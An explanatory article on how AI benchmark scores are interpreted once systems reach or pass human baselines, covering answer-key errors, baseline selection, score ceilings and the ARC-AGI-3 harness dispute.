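# AI benchmarks after human-level performance: what scores mean when systems outperform people

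## What do people contribute to an AI benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The tasks can be exam questions, programming jobs, puzzles or office work. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a new model, customers compare them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge how fast AI is advancing.

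People supply the tasks for most benchmarks, the correct answers and the level of performance that counts as good. This works well as long as they know more than the systems they are testing, which is no longer the case on a growing number of tests. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the official page of a difficult academic test from 2025, explains that leading models had reached or passed human level on two older tests, MMLU and GPQA, so a good score on either was no longer a strong sign of progress.

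### A test with ten items

Suppose a lecturer in probability wants to know which of several AI systems is best at her subject. She writes ten problems, called items, and an answer key listing the answer that will count as correct for each. Her scoring rule gives one point for each item on which a system's final answer agrees with the key. Systems may write the same answer differently, such as 0.5 and "one half", so she has an assistant act as the grader, the person or program that decides whether an answer agrees with the key.

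Finally, she gives the same ten problems to forty second-year students, who have an hour and no books. They average 5 points. This average is her human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people under stated conditions. A system that also scores 5 is human-level on her test, but only relative to second-year students working under those conditions. The baseline doesn't measure how the system compares with the lecturer. A system is "superhuman" if it beats the best people measured. If the best student scored 8, a system that scores 7 has beaten the average student but is not superhuman.

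Published benchmarks have the same parts, though the grader is often a machine. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the testing company Artificial Analysis, describes the nine benchmarks in its overall index. Their graders include programs that run a system's code against tests and language models that compare an answer with a key or a list of criteria. For Humanity's Last Exam, Scale Labs uses an older OpenAI model, o3-mini, to pick out the final answer and compare it with the key. Scale Labs warns that another model might decide borderline cases differently, such as how much precision is enough. Such a grader needs little knowledge of the subject because the key supplies the correct answer.

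### When the system is better than the authors

In the lecturer's test, people write the tasks, supply and check the answers, and set the level used to interpret a score. Any one of these three contributions can fail even when the other two are sound.

People write a benchmark's tasks, and their own ability can limit how well those tasks distinguish between systems. Suppose the lecturer's answer key has no mistakes and the students' average is sound, but two of the systems are now better at probability than she is, one slightly and one by a wide margin. Both score 10. She can tell that they are good but not which is better, because she knows no problem that only one of them could solve.

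Scale and the nonprofit Center for AI Safety offered $500,000 in prizes for questions for Humanity's Last Exam. They sent human reviewers only the questions that several leading models could not answer, or, if multiple-choice, could answer no better than by guessing. Only 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions got that far, so more than four out of five attempts, in a competition aimed at subject experts, failed to stump models that are now about two years old. The filter also explains much of why scores were low at launch. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports 2.7% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 8% for its stronger o1. These scores are a poor measure of how much academic knowledge the models lacked, because the organisers kept questions that models had failed.

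A faulty answer key causes a different problem. One of the lecturer's items asks how many times, on average, one must toss a fair coin to get two heads in a row. She reasons that two tosses both come up heads one time in four, and puts 4 in the key. The right answer is 6, because a tail after a head means starting over. (If E is the average number of tosses from the start and F is the average number still needed after one head, then E = 1 + F/2 + E/2 and F = 1 + E/2, which gives E = 6.) Under the lecturer's key, a system loses the point for answering 6 and earns it for repeating her mistake.

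The faulty item hardly mattered while systems were weak. A system that scored 4 out of 10 had lost six points, at most one of them unfairly. A system that makes no mistakes scores 9 instead of 10 only because of the faulty item, and the lecturer will naturally blame the system for the missing point. Real answer keys contain such errors too. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam rewarded outsiders for finding mistakes until March 2025 and removed the ones they confirmed. The Center for AI Safety was still issuing a corrected edition in September 2026, after a further year of checks by its own staff and outside experts.

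The level can fail even when the tasks and answers are sound. Suppose the lecturer finds ninety much harder problems, with answers that a computer has verified by exhaustive calculation. Neither she nor her students solve any of them, but one system solves 30 and another 60. The new problems separate the systems and the answer key is correct, but nobody scores near 60, so she can't interpret that score by comparing it with people's scores. She could do this on the old test, where a 5 was the level of second-year students, and anyone who has taught second-year students has some idea of what they can do. On the new test, she can report that one system solved twice as many of these particular problems as the other, but this doesn't show that it is twice as good at probability.

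GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 hard science questions. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* reports that experts with PhDs get 65% of them right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34%, even with access to the web. A system that scores 50% falls between these two groups, so a reader knows roughly what its score means. Systems that score 85% and 95% are both above the experts, and the test's makers measured no difference between people that corresponds to the ten points between those systems.

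A human baseline may also come from only a few people. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes how *SuperGLUE*, a 2019 set of language-understanding tasks, got its baseline. Its makers took the human scores for four tasks from earlier papers and measured six themselves. For those six, they hired crowdworkers, kept those who did at least as well as the median worker in a short training round, and took the majority vote of five workers on 100 items per task. The measured scores therefore reflect a small panel chosen for doing well, and researchers dispute whether such baselines are fair to people or to machines.

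Riemer and Peter have a more basic objection to applying human performance levels to AI. A student who does well on the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because in people the understanding that passes the exam carries over to the job. For an AI system, they argue, the exam measures only performance on the exam. They are right that the link between exam and job is a fact about people and has to be established separately for machines. But their claim goes too far, because researchers can measure whether high-scoring systems also do better legal work. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) uses the term "jagged intelligence" for systems that can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet have picked 9.11 as larger than 9.9. Few people have that profile, so a human-level score is still a poor guide to what else such a system can do.

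### Human baseline, score ceiling and saturation

A benchmark can still distinguish between systems after they pass the human baseline. It is saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best systems from one another. Its score ceiling is the highest score it can award, or the highest that errors in its answer key allow. On the lecturer's original ten items, the students' baseline is 5 and the nominal ceiling is 10, but the coin-toss error lowers the ceiling to 9 for a system that answers everything correctly.

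| System | Score in year one | Score in year two |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 9 |
| C | 8 | 9 |

In year one all three systems are above the human baseline, and the test still does its job, with C ahead of B and B ahead of A. In year two each system gets everything right except the item with the wrong key. All three are at the ceiling and the test is saturated. (On ten items a gap of one point could easily be luck. A real benchmark needs many more items, or many repeat runs, before such a ranking means much.)

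A test can also saturate below the ceiling. If all three systems found eight items easy and none could answer the ninth, they would tie at 8. A test can still be useful when one system reaches the ceiling. If C had scored 9 in year one, the ranking would have been the same. The human baseline can even be above the ceiling. If the lecturer gave the test to colleagues who shared her mistake about the coin and got everything else right, they would score 10, and a system that made no mistakes would score 9 and look slightly worse than people.

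The scoring rule also affects how well a benchmark separates models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. When single answers were scored, the five best models got between 96% and 98%, which leaves little room to rank them. With the same prompts and answer key, the same five ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% when a model had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and a whole family of prompts. The team chose prompts partly for "shock value", the surprise of seeing a leading model fail, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail at easy tasks in general.

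### From GLUE to Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known language benchmarks have been replaced every few years by harder ones. GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, appeared in 2018, when the best system averaged 70.0. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured a human average of 87.1, using crowdworkers who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. The best system scored 83.9 as of May 24, 2019. Systems overtook the crowdworkers within the year, as noted in *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), which presented GLUE's replacement. The new benchmark had launched in May 2019 with a human baseline of 89.8. By March 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa was in first place with 90.3, according to the AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field. It outscored people on average, though not on every task. MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice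 questions in 57 subjects, came out in September 2020. Its human figure was an estimate for experts, by coincidence also 89.8, and Google's Gemini Ultra passed it with 90.0% in December 2023. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) followed in January 2025 with questions at the edge of academic knowledge, and its final version has 2,500 of them. The top score on the official leaderboard is 54.8%, but Vellum, a software company, quotes higher figures from Anthropic for its model Claude Fable 5.1: 60.9% from the model alone and 65.0% with tools. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can see, store and use. Anthropic has since released a successor, Fable 5.2, so the best current system may well do better.

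The official leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam includes no human baseline. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. That figure relies on a different specialist for each subject, and no single person could expect to come near it on an exam that covers topics from Palmyrene inscriptions to hummingbird tendons. A system that scores 60% is therefore behind the specialists as a group but very probably ahead of any one person. Scale Labs cautions that even high accuracy on the exam's closed-ended questions would not by itself be a sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that does at least as well as people across a wide range of tasks.

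## When does beating the human baseline show that a system is better than people?

A system is called "superhuman" on a benchmark when its score beats a human one, but published reports often give very little information about the human score. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a system answers questions about an image. Fifty-two of the papers gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without stating how many people had taken the test. One paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and one gave their screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but readers cannot tell from the papers.

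The same system score can fall above or below the human baseline, depending on who was tested, what conditions they worked under and how their answers were combined.

### One score against five students

Suppose the lecturer corrects the coin-toss answer in her key and gives the ten items to five graduate students. Four of the five repeat her old mistake on the coin-toss question, which is item 10. In the table, 1 marks a correct answer.

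| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Dev | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Eva | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

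A system that scores 7 beats the average student, who scores 6, but it loses to Ana and falls two points short of the majority vote. A company could report only the first comparison and still be telling the truth. Even a system that beat Ana would have beaten only the best of five graduate students.

The majority vote beats every student because the students mostly get different items wrong. If five people each get 80% of yes-or-no items right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8⁵ + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 10(0.8³)(0.2²), or about 94%. This kind of baseline measures the accuracy of a group, which perhaps none of its members could reach alone.

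Something similar happened with Humanity's First Exam, the test of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 candidate prompts with nothing but pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. A single person's answer was right 80.3% of the time. The team then dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four had solved, which left 251, and kept 136 of those for the final test. On these 136 the figure was 90.8%. The selection raised the human baseline by ten points without anyone answering better. It also means that a majority vote on those prompts would score 100%, since the team kept only prompts that a majority had solved. The leading models' 96% to 98% on single answers therefore beats one person and loses to four. (This comparison is rough, because people answered one prompt from each family of four and the models answered them all.)

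Voting can't help when people know too little or share the same mistake. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), fifteen practitioners predicted the results of past A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows two versions of a product to different users. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 out of 50. A system could beat these experts by scoring slightly above chance, which would be little evidence of skill.

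### Which people, and under what conditions

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported a bar exam score in the 90th percentile. One Useful Thing's newsletter essay *Superhuman?* describes a later analysis that put the model in the 69th percentile overall and the 48th among people who pass, slightly below the typical successful candidate. The essay uses "superhuman" to describe a system that is better than most people, or even most experts, which is a much weaker claim than beating the best.

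Some papers do describe their human participants in enough detail for readers to know roughly whom a model has beaten. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests how well models predict the results of scientific experiments, recruited a separate group of specialists, 74.4% of them with doctorates, and matched each one to tasks in their own area. These specialists answered the questions twice, the second time with the same background information that the models received.

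*Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) compares models with a human average of 87.7%, taken from an online course on shipping dangerous goods. The students range from newcomers to experienced staff renewing their certificates, and they take the test straight after the lesson. Both the students and the models answered from memory, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But a shipping clerk would look the rule up, and in that job any score below 100% means a breach of the regulations. A model that scores 90% beats the students' average on recall but still isn't accurate enough to do the clerk's job.

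Kang and colleagues measured how much testing conditions affect human scores. They took 960 items from ten visual benchmarks, cut each to two answer options, and tested people under four conditions. Participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after it. Average accuracy among the online participants ranged from 66.9% for those who saw the image briefly and then read the question to 81.0% for those who read the question first and had unlimited viewing time. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first group and 6 beat the second.

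V\*, one of the ten benchmarks, asks about small details in large pictures. The published human score is 98.95%, but people in the new experiment reached at most 60.6%, even with only two options per question. The new experiment doesn't refute the old figure, because it used only a sample of 96 items and people couldn't zoom in. Still, a model that scores 80% is far below the published human baseline and far above the new one.

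Kang and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same items, answer options and scoring, and letting people read the question first and look as long as they want. Where details matter, researchers should allow zooming or label the human score as limited by the display. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what models can do in chemistry and biology, recommends that developers report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had, or explain why there is no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports from three developers with this standard and found that they supplied many of the details inconsistently and left a few out.

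### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

By 2023, specialised language systems scored above the human baseline on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks. They also beat it by 8.3 and 4.1 points on the two versions of SQuAD, a reading test with passages from Wikipedia. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* examined how the human scores were obtained and concluded that they could not support claims of superhuman ability.

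The systems took the full tests, while people usually answered a sample. On BoolQ, a SuperGLUE task with yes-or-no questions, people answered 100 items, about 3% of the test, and scored 89.0%. The best system scored 92.4%. Sampling doesn't favour either side, but with 100 items the margin of error on the human score is about six points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could be due to chance.

Pay for the workers who provided the human baselines ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on the six for which SuperGLUE collected its own human scores, and was not reported for one task. The lowest-paid workers may not have tried very hard. The human score for one vocabulary task, 80%, is an average of individual scores, while most of the others are based on a majority vote. The first version of SQuAD took one worker's answer as the human attempt and treated the other workers' answers as correct,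 so an honest disagreement over which words to highlight could count as a human error.

Some answers in the answer key were also wrong. In one item, the question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. Shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo according to the passage, but the answer marked correct is yes. A careful reader loses the point, but a system may gain it by learning accidental patterns in its training data that also appear in the test.

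Majority votes raise the human baseline, while low pay and bad answer keys lower it. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* therefore claims only that nobody had compared people and systems properly, not that people were still ahead. The systems it discusses are now outdated. ChatGPT, then new, scored well below both people and the specialised systems on these tests.

### The 5% human error rate on ImageNet

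In the ImageNet contest, systems sorted photographs into 1,000 classes. A system had five guesses per photograph and was right if any of them matched the label. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, still gives the error rate of "a trained human" as about 5%, a number that comes from one person. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, describes two annotators, one who labelled 1,500 test images and one who labelled 258. The annotator who labelled 1,500 got 5.1% of them wrong, and this became the human level because it was the better result.

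Untrained people do much worse on ImageNet than trained ones. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) describes an informal trial in which five people had error rates between 11% and 26%, with a median of 19%. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, had an error rate of 15.3%, already lower than the median participant's.

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) made the first published claim to have beaten the trained annotator, with an error rate of 4.94% against the annotator's 5.1%. That difference amounts to two or three images in 1,500. With a sample of that size, the annotator's score has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, several times the gap. The result showed that a system had matched one well-prepared person. The paper itself warned that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general.

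Allowing five guesses also made the task easier for reasons that had little to do with vision. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, note that ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can guess all five and be certain to be marked correct. They allowed one guess instead and accepted any label that applied to the picture. Five of the researchers trained on 3,000 images, with a 400-page guide to the classes, and then labelled 2,000 more. Half of these came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs that some of the same researchers had collected by closely following the original procedure.

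| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five people | 97.3% | 96.7% |
| Average of the five | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Worst of the five | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| FixRes, a leading model | 95.5% | 89.6% |

The model was slightly more accurate than the average person on the original images, but less accurate than the best person. On the new images, it was less accurate than all five people. The people's accuracy hardly changed between the two sets, while every model in the study lost accuracy.

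Two years later, models had moved ahead of people on the original images. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the remaining errors of two strong models and found that nearly half were not errors. With corrected labels, the better model scored 98.6% and the best of the five people scored 97.4%. The model's lead came from the animal images, which include more than a hundred dog breeds that are hard for anyone to tell apart. On objects, the person was still ahead, by 99.0% to 98.8%. So a system beat the best person measured, who was the best of only five researchers, about seven years after the first claim. The contest's classification track had already closed after 2017.

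### From beginners to world records on Atari

Researchers have long tested game-playing systems on several dozen Atari video games. Scores in different games aren't comparable, so they convert each one to a human-normalised score:

100 × (system's score − random play) ÷ (human score − random play)

A system that plays no better than random gets 0%, and one that matches the human reference gets 100%. The result depends heavily on which human is the reference. Suppose random play earns 100 points, the reference player earns 1,100, and the world record is 45,100. A system that earns 2,100 points scores 200% when measured against the reference player and 4.4% when measured against the record.

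Those invented figures are close to what happened. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) put the world records on the usual scale. They describe that scale's human reference, which came from a 2015 paper, as a beginner's level. The median record was 4,400%. Rainbow, then the leading system, had a median of 200%, above the human reference but far below the median record. Measured against the records, their own improved version of Rainbow reached a median of 3.1% and beat the record in 4 of 58 games.

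They also changed the time limit. Researchers usually stopped a game after 30 minutes, while people had set their records over several hours. Under the old limit the improved system would have beaten only one record, so this correction favoured the machine. But a record is the best result any player has registered, while the system's score was an average over 100 games. A system could therefore be better than the record holder on average and still fall short of the record. World records are a better test of "superhuman" than a beginner's score, but they are a rather severe one.

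In 2020 a system outscored the 2015 human reference player in all 57 Atari games of the standard set, and its developers called it superhuman. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) rejected that claim and argued for using human world records as the baseline. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counted the games in which a system equaled or beat the human world record. The 2020 claim therefore holds against the reference player, but a claim to beat the best human players has to rest on the count of records.

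### Do human experts score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam?

Live Science gives no source for its figure of around 90%, which others had quoted earlier. Bronsdon (2025) wrote in *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, a blog post for the software company Galileo, that "human grad students" reach nearly 90%. IntuitionLabs gives the same figure for experts, but also says that the study behind the exam did not directly measure an overall human score.

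That remark fits the article in *Nature* by the exam's organisers, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Its main text describes a gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but lists scores only for eight models and none for people. The reviewers who approved the questions aren't a baseline, because each question came with its answer and a worked solution. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices attempted some of the questions, but their results can't support a claim about experts.

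No study appears to support the claim that experts score 90% on Humanity's Last Exam. The number may come from MMLU, an older multiple-choice test on which experts were estimated to score 89.8%. This is a guess, based partly on the fact that *Superhuman?* says of MMLU, in almost the same wording, that experts "apparently score 90% in their fields". Without a measured expert score, nobody can say how far a system that scores 60% is behind the specialists, or whether it is behind them at all. To find out, researchers would have to recruit specialists in over a hundred subjects and test them on questions they hadn't written.

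### Performance, competence and what users need

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. A fluent speaker who makes mistakes late at night still knows the language. A claim that machines are better than people is usually about competence, but a benchmark records performance.

A human score can be too low for reasons that have little to do with ability. On one V\* item in Kang and colleagues' study, 13 of 14 models of the most capable type answered correctly, but at most two of the five or so people who saw it under each condition did. The researchers suspect that some details in these pictures are too small to make out on a fixed-size screen. On ImageNet, one of the two main causes of human error was that annotators didn't realise a class was on the list. For example, an annotator might recognise an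 elephant without knowing that "tusker" was one of the permitted answers.

Machine scores, by contrast, can be too high. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* gives the example of tests in which a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. Some models did surprisingly well without seeing the first sentence. The crowdworkers who wrote the items had often used words like "not" in second sentences that contradicted the first, and the models relied on these words. When other researchers wrote items in which such clues pointed to the wrong answer, an early language model called BERT fell from near-human accuracy to chance or below.

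Users care about results, so a higher score is a good reason to choose a system when the job looks like the test. If a program sorts a museum's photographs more accurately than the staff do, the museum has little reason to ask whether the program understands them. It would also be odd to reject the program because the staff had small screens, if those are the screens they work with. But a user's own material always differs somewhat from a benchmark's, so competence still matters because it predicts results on items nobody has tested yet. FixRes went from above average to worst in its group when the only change was that the photographs were new.

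An average score also doesn't show which mistakes a system makes. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that about 36% of the better model's remaining errors were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong. A museum might prefer a sorter that made more errors if it only confused similar breeds of terrier. Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue more broadly in *Pathways to AGI* that a system can be superhuman on well-specified tasks and still brittle when goals conflict and information is missing. The museum could best decide whether to use a system by comparing it, on the museum's own photographs, with its own staff, who can zoom in, look things up and ask a colleague.

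## What happened to ARC-AGI-3 when a model passed its human baseline?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released it in March 2026, when the best model scored 0.5%. Less than six months later, a model scored 99.9%. The foundation itself tested people on every game and published hundreds of recordings of their play, so outsiders can check what the human baseline consists of.

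### How the games work

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and, in some games, the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the goal is or what the keys do. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, such as green for "go", because the designers wanted to test how well a player works out new rules. The first level is easy and introduces the main idea, and later levels combine it with others. In one public game, the player has to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

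The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes three sets of games. Anyone can play the 25 public games. The foundation uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models, which run on their developers' servers, and keeps another 55 fully private for its yearly competition. It discounts scores on the public games and, to show why, released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

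### Counting moves

The score depends on how many actions a system needs to finish each level of a game it hasn't seen before. Only moves in the game count, so a system can think for as long as it likes at no cost. For a completed level,

level score = (human actions ÷ system's actions)²

up to a maximum of 115%. An unfinished level scores 0. The first three rows below are examples from the documentation by ARC Prize, for a level with a human baseline of 10 actions. The last two apply the same formula to a system that needs fewer actions than people.

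| Actions used | Before the cap | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 123% | 115% |
| 5 | 400% | 115% |

Without the square, a system that took twice as many actions as people would still earn 50%, which the foundation considered too generous. (The formula printed in the technical report applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text of the report and the documentation both give 115%.)

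Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A system that finishes only the first four can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) ÷ 15, or 66.7%. That limit holds even if it beats people on all four, because the foundation also caps the game score at the weighted share of levels completed. Without that cap, scoring 115% on each of the four levels would earn 76.7%. The total score is the average over all games.

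### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests with 458 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, and nobody told them the games were related to AI. The technical report, which lists 486 participants, says staff asked people to wrap up after 20 minutes on a game and stopped them after 30.

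About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard, not that most people can solve each one. In its table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished.

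A game that most people fail can easily pass the foundation's test. If each person has a 20% chance of solving a game, the chance that at least two out of ten people solve it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ − 10(0.2)(0.8⁹), or about 62%. So the 100% figure is partly a result of selection, like the human score on Humanity's First Exam. But 42% probably understates what people could do with more time or a stronger reason to persist, since half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes.

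The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. If an even number completed it, the foundation uses the higher of the two middle counts. Only two of the fourteen players completed the last level of bp35, so its baseline is the action count of the slower one. The final levels have the most weight in the score, but their baselines are based on the fewest people.

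A person who matched the baseline on every level would do much better than a typical participant. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's recordings that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A score of 100% is better understood as the level of someone who finishes every game in about as many moves as others who got that far.

### The changes of April 2026

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it scored each level against the second-best human player and capped the level score at 100%. In April it replaced the second-best player with the median player. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible moves, so a strict baseline lowered scores for bad luck.

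The difference can be large on a single level. If five people finish a level in 20, 24, 30, 41 and 60 actions, a system that needs 30 would have scored (24 ÷ 30)², or 64%, under the old rule, but scores 100% under the new one. But the foundation put the net effect of its April changes at only half a percentage point, for both people and AI.

It also raised the cap from 100% to 115%. Under the old cap, a player could beat the baseline by a wide margin on every level but one and still score below 100%. Now a good level can make up for a poor one. A system can therefore score 100% without matching the human baseline on every level, contrary to the foundation's announcement. In a five-level game, a system that scores 115% on the first four levels needs only 70% on the fifth to reach 100% overall, since (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.70) ÷ 15 = 1. It can get that score on the fifth level while using almost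 20% more actions than the baseline.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists 7.78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on July 9 and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on July 24. On September 2, OpenAI's GPT-6 passed the human baseline.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the strongest version of Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another. With the second harness and the highest reasoning setting, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Astra described the games in its own shorthand, writing "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position, for example.

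The official score reflects little of this lead because it caps each level at 115%. Without the cap, a level solved in 48.3% of the human actions would earn (1 ÷ 0.483)², or about 430%. A system can reach the cap by using just 7% fewer actions than the human baseline. Each game's score is also capped at 100%, so a system that already matches people on every level gains nothing by playing better. A successor that needed half as many actions as Astra would score at most a tenth of a point more.

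The cap was reasonable when models scored below 1%, because it kept a lucky shortcut on one level from distorting the average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing more moves than people even after they learned to finish the games. Brute-force systems still do, but leading models are more all-or-nothing. Once they understand a game, they generally play it about as efficiently as people.

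None of this shows that Astra is superhuman. The foundation compared it with the median finisher, and using half as many moves as the median might not beat the fastest of ten players. Astra also cost much more than a person, at $18,817 for the 55-game run that scored 99.9%, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid people roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### The dispute over the harness

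The 37-point gap between Astra's two scores reflects a dispute over outside help that began before the model came out. At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. The technical report argues that a future AGI shouldn't need outside help designed for a particular task, and that results obtained with such help reflect its designers' abilities more than the model's. It cites a test in which a harness built at Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another game.

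In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) reported a score of 98.98% for a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The best score the foundation had verified by then was 7.78%. The two scores aren't comparable, because the team used the public games, used a second model to rerun the games on which its system had scored below 80, and kept the better result. But GPT-5.6 alone reached 95.35% with the same harness, so the model could clearly do far more than you would expect from its official score.

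OpenAI made a narrower complaint. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders point out that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 could see its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them. Once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of dropping it. It uses both settings in its own products. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

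The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games and Opus 5's is for the semi-private ones. ARC Prize's technical report says the semi-private games are harder, but its current testing policy says the public ones are.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He still ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but he did not object to general settings that every customer can use. He said that different settings for different companies might create "a potential parity issue", but he found this acceptable as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

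The foundation now publishes two scores. Its Standard harness is the same for all companies, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for preserving reasoning and summarising long games. With the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". That last result suggests that a better record of the game helps, as well as access to past reasoning.

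### What would equal conditions require?

The foundation says it tries to give people and machines the same test. Both start without instructions and know only which controls they have. The Provider Adapter is closer to the memory conditions people had, because a person who forms a plan on one move still remembers it on the next. The Standard harness is more like testing someone who forgets each thought and has to rely on notes. That is a legitimate test, but the foundation has no baseline from people who played that way. So the 99.9% is the fairer figure to compare with the human baseline.

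The foundation also ran Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. Astra used it to write maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. The human participants had neither a code interpreter nor a scratchpad, so the foundation attributes these results to the model and its tools combined.

The display, by contrast, favours people, who saw coloured shapes while models received each picture as text. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five public games in short strings of text. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official test, finished every level of all five, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the model. The text versions aren't exact copies and may have lost some of the spatial reasoning that made the originals hard. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the technical report's claim that the format isn't what limits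 models. The report bases that claim on games that models solved with a specially built harness, which may have made up for the format.

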